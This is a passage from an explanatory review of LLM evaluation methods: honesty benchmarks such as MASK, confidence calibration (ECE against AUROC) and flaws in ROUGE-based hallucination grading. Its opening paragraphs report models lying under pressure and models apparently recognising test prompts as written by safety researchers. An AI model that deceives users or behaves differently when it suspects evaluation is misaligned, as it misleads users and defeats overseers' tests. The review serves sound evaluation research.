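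Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would encounter in real use. The larger, newer models mostly found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers note that the question itself may have made the models suspicious, so these answers don't prove that the models were suspicious while responding to MASK.

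Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obviously fictional settings. They also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, out of character, whether the reply it had given under pressure was true. Its answer agreed with the label in 83.6% of the clear cases, which is good evidence that the model could tell its statements were false. The check can't settle the objection about role-play, because an actor would also admit afterwards that the lines were untrue.

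A second objection is that a prompt may change what the model believes, in which case a reply that contradicts its earlier belief would be honest. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, and they think it may have sincerely believed the claim. But on MASK's own prompts, Gemini nearly always dropped its assigned identity once they told it to stop role-playing, so role-play seems the more serious problem for MASK.

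### Harm, willingness and knowledge of limits

The natural denominator for measuring harm to users is all the questions they ask. Fable 5.2's 12% is therefore a better guide than its 57% to how often it would mislead someone whose questions are about as hard as the benchmark's. MASK's lie rate doesn't show how often users would be misled, because its prompts were written to provoke lies and ordinary requests mostly aren't. Role-play matters less for harm, since a false press statement can mislead the public even if the model was role-playing when it wrote it.

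The hallucination rate comes closest to measuring whether a model knows its limits, but it covers only half of that ability. If abstaining is treated as a prediction that the model would answer wrongly, one minus the hallucination rate resembles the recall of that prediction. It should be reported with a false positive rate, which here is the share of the questions a model could get right that it declines. A second run with a stated penalty of zero would supply that share. The hallucination rate is also computed on a different set of questions for each model, because it uses only those the model did not answer correctly. For a strong model these are the hardest in the benchmark, while for a weak one they include many easy ones. It would be fairer to compare two models only on questions that neither gets right when forced to answer.

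The confident-error rate has the same flaw if its denominator is all errors, instead of all answers or all confident answers. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 40 of them confident, for a rate of 40%. If it then corrects 50 of the 60 hesitant errors, the rate rises to 80%, although the model still makes 40 confident errors. Someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer needs the share of confident answers that are wrong.

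A measure of willingness to deceive should exclude cases where the model has no belief, because it had no opportunity to lie. It should include evasive replies, because the model could have lied but evaded instead. Ren and colleagues use this denominator in their check on model scale, but their full table of results reports only the shares of honest replies and lies. Unless the table also lists evasions and missing beliefs separately, readers can't distinguish a model that avoided lying from one that had no belief to contradict.

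## Confidence in answers: calibration error against ranking

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it states or by the probability it gives to its answer's tokens, and studies that compare the two have disagreed about which is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found that either measure could come out ahead on the same set of answers, depending on the metric and on the prompt used to calculate the token probability.

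Kim and Kang put questions from four datasets to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then held the answers, stated probabilities and right-or-wrong labels fixed, inserted each answer after several different prompts, and calculated its token probability after each one. They took the geometric mean over the answer's tokens so that length alone wouldn't lower the score.

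| Signal (averages over 20 settings) | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated probability | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

After the bare question, token probability has the better ECE, but stated confidence has the better AUROC. After the prompt that produced the answers, token probability is better on both.

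The two token rows have almost the same ECE, although the second ranks answers far better. The probabilities are mostly too low after the bare question, while they are too high after the original prompt, but the errors happen to be about equally large on average.

### Why a prompt can change the order of the answers

A prompt that multiplied every probability by the same factor would leave AUROC unchanged, so the original prompt must affect some answers more than others.

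Suppose someone asks a chat model for the capital of Australia. The model knows it, but would normally reply in a full sentence that starts with "The", so it gives "Canberra" as the first word a probability of only 0.05. Asked when some obscure company was founded, it would reply with just a year, and it gives its wrong guess, 1912, a probability of 0.20. The wrong answer ranks higher. If the prompt asks for the shortest possible answer, "Canberra" might rise to 0.97 and "1912" to 0.35, and the order is now right. After the bare question, the probability partly measured how the model likes to phrase its replies. (These numbers are invented.)

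Kim and Kang's results fit this explanation, though they didn't test it directly. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, not a complete sentence, raised the mean token probability from 0.185 to 0.562 and AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. With the rest of the original prompt in place, AUROC was 0.759 without that request and 0.757 with it.

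The short-answer instruction alone, which doesn't mention confidence, puts token probability ahead of stated confidence on AUROC by 0.019. So the large lead of stated confidence in the first comparison came from reading the tokens after a question that a chat model wouldn't normally answer in two words.

The model's answers get higher token probabilities after the original prompt, where the model chose them. In that context, its original answers got token probabilities 0.187 higher than answers it had given under the short-answer instruction. This doesn't by itself give the original prompt an unfair advantage in ranking, because higher probabilities don't necessarily improve the order. Kim and Kang also repeated the comparison with the short-answer replies. AUROC was 0.775 after the short-answer prompt that had produced them, 0.730 after the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question,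 which again did badly.

The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in the base versions of the five original models, which have had no instruction tuning, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. This is consistent with the effect coming from a trained tendency to reply in sentences, but the base models often did not follow the requested format, so many of their answers were left out of the analysis.

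### The settings in which the winner changed

Moving from the bare question to the original prompt changed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 settings. In all 8, the 95% intervals excluded a tie under both prompts. The signal with the higher AUROC changed in 13 settings, and in 8 of those the intervals excluded a tie under both prompts. All 13 changes were from stated confidence to token probability, because the AUROC of token probability rose in every setting while that of stated confidence stayed the same.

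The ECE changes varied in direction. In three of them, on the science question set SciQ with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-3-8B, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt.

Which prompt gives the lower ECE depends largely on how many answers are right, because ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Mean token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so the bare question should give the lower ECE when accuracy is below about 0.44, the midpoint, and the original prompt should when accuracy is above it. The results roughly match this. Token probability was better calibrated after the original prompt in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%. A harder set of questions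 can therefore reverse a conclusion based on ECE even if the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

A stricter grading rule can do the same. By default, Kim and Kang accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. When they required an exact match instead, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average over 15 settings (they left out TruthfulQA, where almost nothing matched exactly). After the bare question, token probability was usually below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so the fall in accuracy brought accuracy closer to token probability and further from stated confidence. The gap between the two ECEs changed by 0.181, out of a possible 0.212 (twice the fall in accuracy). After the original prompt, both signals were above accuracy, so both ECEs rose and the gap changed by only 0.005. The AUROC gap changed by about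 0.03 under either prompt.

### What recalibration can repair

A constant forecast can have an ECE of zero, so nobody should expect ECE to measure ranking. As with monitor A, recalibrating on labelled answers can bring a bad ECE close to zero, but it leaves AUROC where it was as long as the answers keep their order. (Isotonic regression, a common method, can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which may shift AUROC a little.)

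Kim and Kang recalibrated the token probabilities separately for each prompt. The Brier score was then 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. The labels are the same in both cases, so the base-rate term is the same, and recalibration has removed most of the calibration error. The difference in Brier scores is therefore almost entirely a difference in discrimination, which the nearly equal ECEs did not show.

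However, the correction did not transfer between prompts. When Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic correction under one prompt and applied it under the other, the Brier score rose by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. In both cases it reached about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from always giving 50% confidence. A developer who uses confidence to decide when a model should abstain needs to set the threshold under the prompt that will be used in deployment.

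Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that ECE is statistically biased and sensitive to the choice of bins, but that choice hardly mattered here. Three estimators without fixed bins moved the gap between the signals by an average of 0.027 or less, compared with 0.287 for the change of prompt. The winner still changed in 8 settings with any number of bins from 5 to 50. Binning probably had little effect because the errors mostly had the same sign. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, regardless of how the bins are drawn. Binning matters more for models that are nearly calibrated, or that are overconfident at one end of the scale and underconfident at the other.

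Instruction tuning can improve one metric and worsen the other. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. For confidence taken from token probabilities or from repeated sampling, tuning generally improved AUROC and worsened ECE. A developer who looked only at ECE would conclude that tuning had damaged the signal, although recalibration can repair most of that damage. ECE also depended on the prompt. For the probabilities of the option letters, it averaged 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 under one that asked for a hedged answer.

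AUROC also has a limitation. Here, as in most studies, it pools answers to different questions, so it doesn't isolate how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. To test this, Kim and Kang gave the models a ready-made answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct, once with the reference answer and once with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The right answer got the higher probability in 32% of about 12,500 pairs, the lower in 22%, and the same in 46%. Counting ties as half gives 0.55, barely above chance and far below the pooled 0.702. These pairs come only from questions that some model got wrong, so they are harder than average, but stated confidence still seems to mostly reflect which questions are easy. On TriviaQA, when Kim and Kang replaced the reference answer with another accepted form of it, the models gave that form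 slightly less confidence than the wrong answer.

### The earlier disagreement

Two older studies are often cited on opposite sides. Katherine Tian and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its probabilities. Shiyu Ni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the probabilities did better on less common questions.

The two studies measured confidence differently. According to Kim and Kang's review, Tian and colleagues couldn't get token probabilities, so they drew ten samples for each question and used the share that gave a particular answer. Ni and colleagues used token probabilities, measured under a prompt that also asked the model to say whether it was certain. Their models therefore stated confidence by choosing between two words, while the models in the 2023 study stated a number. Both conclusions could be correct for the signals each study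 used, but they don't establish whether stated confidence is better than token probability in general. There may be no general answer, given how much the prompt and the metric matter.

Kim and Kang list 15 such comparisons from 12 studies. Nine took the probability from a prompt that doesn't ask for confidence, and six from one that does. For four of the 15, the study doesn't explicitly say which kind of prompt it used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main result. That would be an improvement, but the scores would be hard to compare unless each benchmark also gave its full prompt and its rule for grading answers.

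### Grading answers by shared words

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all need to know which answers are right. For free-form answers, researchers have often decided this with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that was designed for scoring summaries. If a model's answer has m words, the reference answer has n, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order has l, then

ROUGE-L = 2l / (m + n)

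An answer counts as right if its score reaches some threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which re-evaluated hallucination detectors with a model judge in place of ROUGE, gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replies in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference is "1813", so the reply scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, any reply of six or more words fails at a threshold of 0.3, even if it is correct. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

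In the study, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. To check both graders, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The published precision and recall figures imply that 70 of the 200 answers were hallucinations.

| Grader | Flagged as hallucinations | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
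| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The last column corrects for chance, so random labels would score 0. Both graders caught nearly all the hallucinations, but ROUGE also flagged 100 answers that people accepted, compared with 24 for the judge.

According to an appendix, the sample consisted of answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. That can't be true of all 200, because ROUGE and the judge each flagged 67 of the 70 hallucinations, so they must have agreed on at least 64. But if the researchers favoured such answers when sampling, 0.142 makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

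The full results still show a large problem. Mistral answered 7.8% of the NQ-Open questions correctly by ROUGE and 39.0% by the judge. When the prompt included five examples with very short answers, accuracy rose to 20.9% by ROUGE but fell slightly, to 35.8%, by the judge. The examples had made Mistral's answers shorter, which raised their ROUGE scores.

### Detectors that had learned to measure length

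The detectors in the study are designed to detect hallucinations without a reference answer. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words on average. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when the model answers the same question several times. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how spread out the model's activations are. The table shows their AUROCs on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, with no examples in the prompt.

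| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Answer length, the best detector in the table under ROUGE, had the largest fall in AUROC, at 0.300, followed by perplexity at 0.268 and effective rank at 0.247. Semantic entropy moved from fifth place to first. The study reports the fall for perplexity as 45.9%, but that is a share of the lower value. As a share of the original AUROC, the fall is 31%.

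Because of ROUGE's formula, long answers nearly always fail, so any measure that rises with length will appear to detect hallucinations. Across the study's data, Eigenscore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank's was 0.76 and 0.80. The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

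Length still helps to detect wrong answers under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. A new detector should therefore have to beat length, whichever grader the researchers use.

For Mistral, the study reports a correlation of 0.55 between AUROCs under ROUGE and under the judge, where each point is one detector on one dataset. If the relationship is linear, the ROUGE results account for about 30% of the variation in the judge results. The correlation depends on the results included. The published AUROCs of the six detectors give about 0.74 without example answers in the prompt and about 0.30 with them. Llama's results changed less than Mistral's, and some improved, such as the AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA,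 which rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

### Random and systematic grading errors

Bad labels don't always favour one detector over another. Let α be the share of right answers among those that the grader calls wrong, and β the share of wrong answers among those it calls right. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, then

measured AUROC − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − ½)

When the grader's errors are unrelated to the detectors' scores, every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the ranking can change when the errors and the scores both depend on something else, such as the length of the answer.

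The formula shows that ROUGE's errors on Mistral's answers can't have been random. ROUGE marked 92.2% of the NQ-Open answers wrong, while the judge marked only 61% wrong. If the judge was right, α was at least 0.34, and random errors would have lowered perplexity's AUROC from 0.584 to 0.556 or less, but under ROUGE it was 0.852.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight measures of uncertainty with seven grading rules, on four datasets and four models. Changing only the grading rule changed how the measures ranked. They also had four annotators label each of 450 answers, and model judges agreed best with the human labels. Baselines that used only answer length did well under word-overlap rules but ranked last under the judges. One variant of ROUGE-L avoids the length problem by counting only how much of the reference appears in the answer, but a model could exploit it by listing several answers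 in case one is right.

A language model used as a judge could create a similar problem if it also helps to compute the confidence, because its mistakes may then affect both the grades and the confidence. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could also affect both when a judge grades answers from a model that states its confidence in words. They don't have evidence that this happens, and it would be harder to notice than an effect of length.

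### Practice since 2025

Model judges have become common in newer work on hallucination detection. *CHORD* (2026) uses one because word overlap produces noisy labels, and *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o for reliability despite its higher cost. *HALP* (2026), which studies models that read images, checked its judge against three experts on 200 examples and found a 97% match. Others also report word overlap. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) uses a judge for its main results and repeats them with ROUGE. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives separate results for a judge and two kinds of word overlap, so readers can check whether a ranking holds across all three.

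Some researchers still grade answers by ROUGE alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use it with a threshold of 0.5 in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, and defend the choice in an appendix. They compare ROUGE-L to a teacher looking for keywords in a short-answer exam, and argue that it is reliable when answers are short and many of them are right. They add that measures of similarity in meaning can reject a right answer over a small difference in wording, but they recommend a more robust measure than ROUGE-L for long answers or conversations.

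The defence of ROUGE is reasonable for answers like the ones they print, most of which are only a few words long. "Yuri Gagarin", for example, scores 0.67 against the reference "gagarin" and passes. But they base the defence on individual cases and don't report how often ROUGE agreed with people. Their detector also uses effective rank, computed over ten sampled answers, and on each of the three models its average AUROC is only 0.002 to 0.003 higher than the best competitor's. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a different version of effective rank was among the detectors whose scores ROUGE inflated most. That doesn't show the new version has the same fault, but even a slight dependence on length could produce a lead that small. Grading the same answers with a judge would show whether the lead depends on ROUGE.

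Researchers who switch to a judge still have to choose a grading rule, because someone has to write the judge's prompt. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria that such prompts often mix up. An answer is a hallucination under the first criterion if it contains anything that the reference doesn't support, and under the second only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. The reply about *Pride and Prejudice* is a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second, because it mentions Jane Austen and the reference is only "1813".

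They compared seven judges with human labels for 900 answers, using the second criterion. Two people agreed well with each other (0.808 after correcting for chance, on a subset of 300), and every automatic method agreed with people substantially less. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge about factual correctness instead of support from the reference improved its agreement with the human labels and reduced the number of right answers it flagged. The judges included recent frontier models, and capability alone didn't determine how prone a judge was to flagging right answers.

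With so many defensible rules, researchers could also pick the one that favours their method. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) did this deliberately to measure the effect. Choosing the most favourable grading rule raised the ranking score of answer length, which does not depend on an answer's content, from 0.312 to 0.562.
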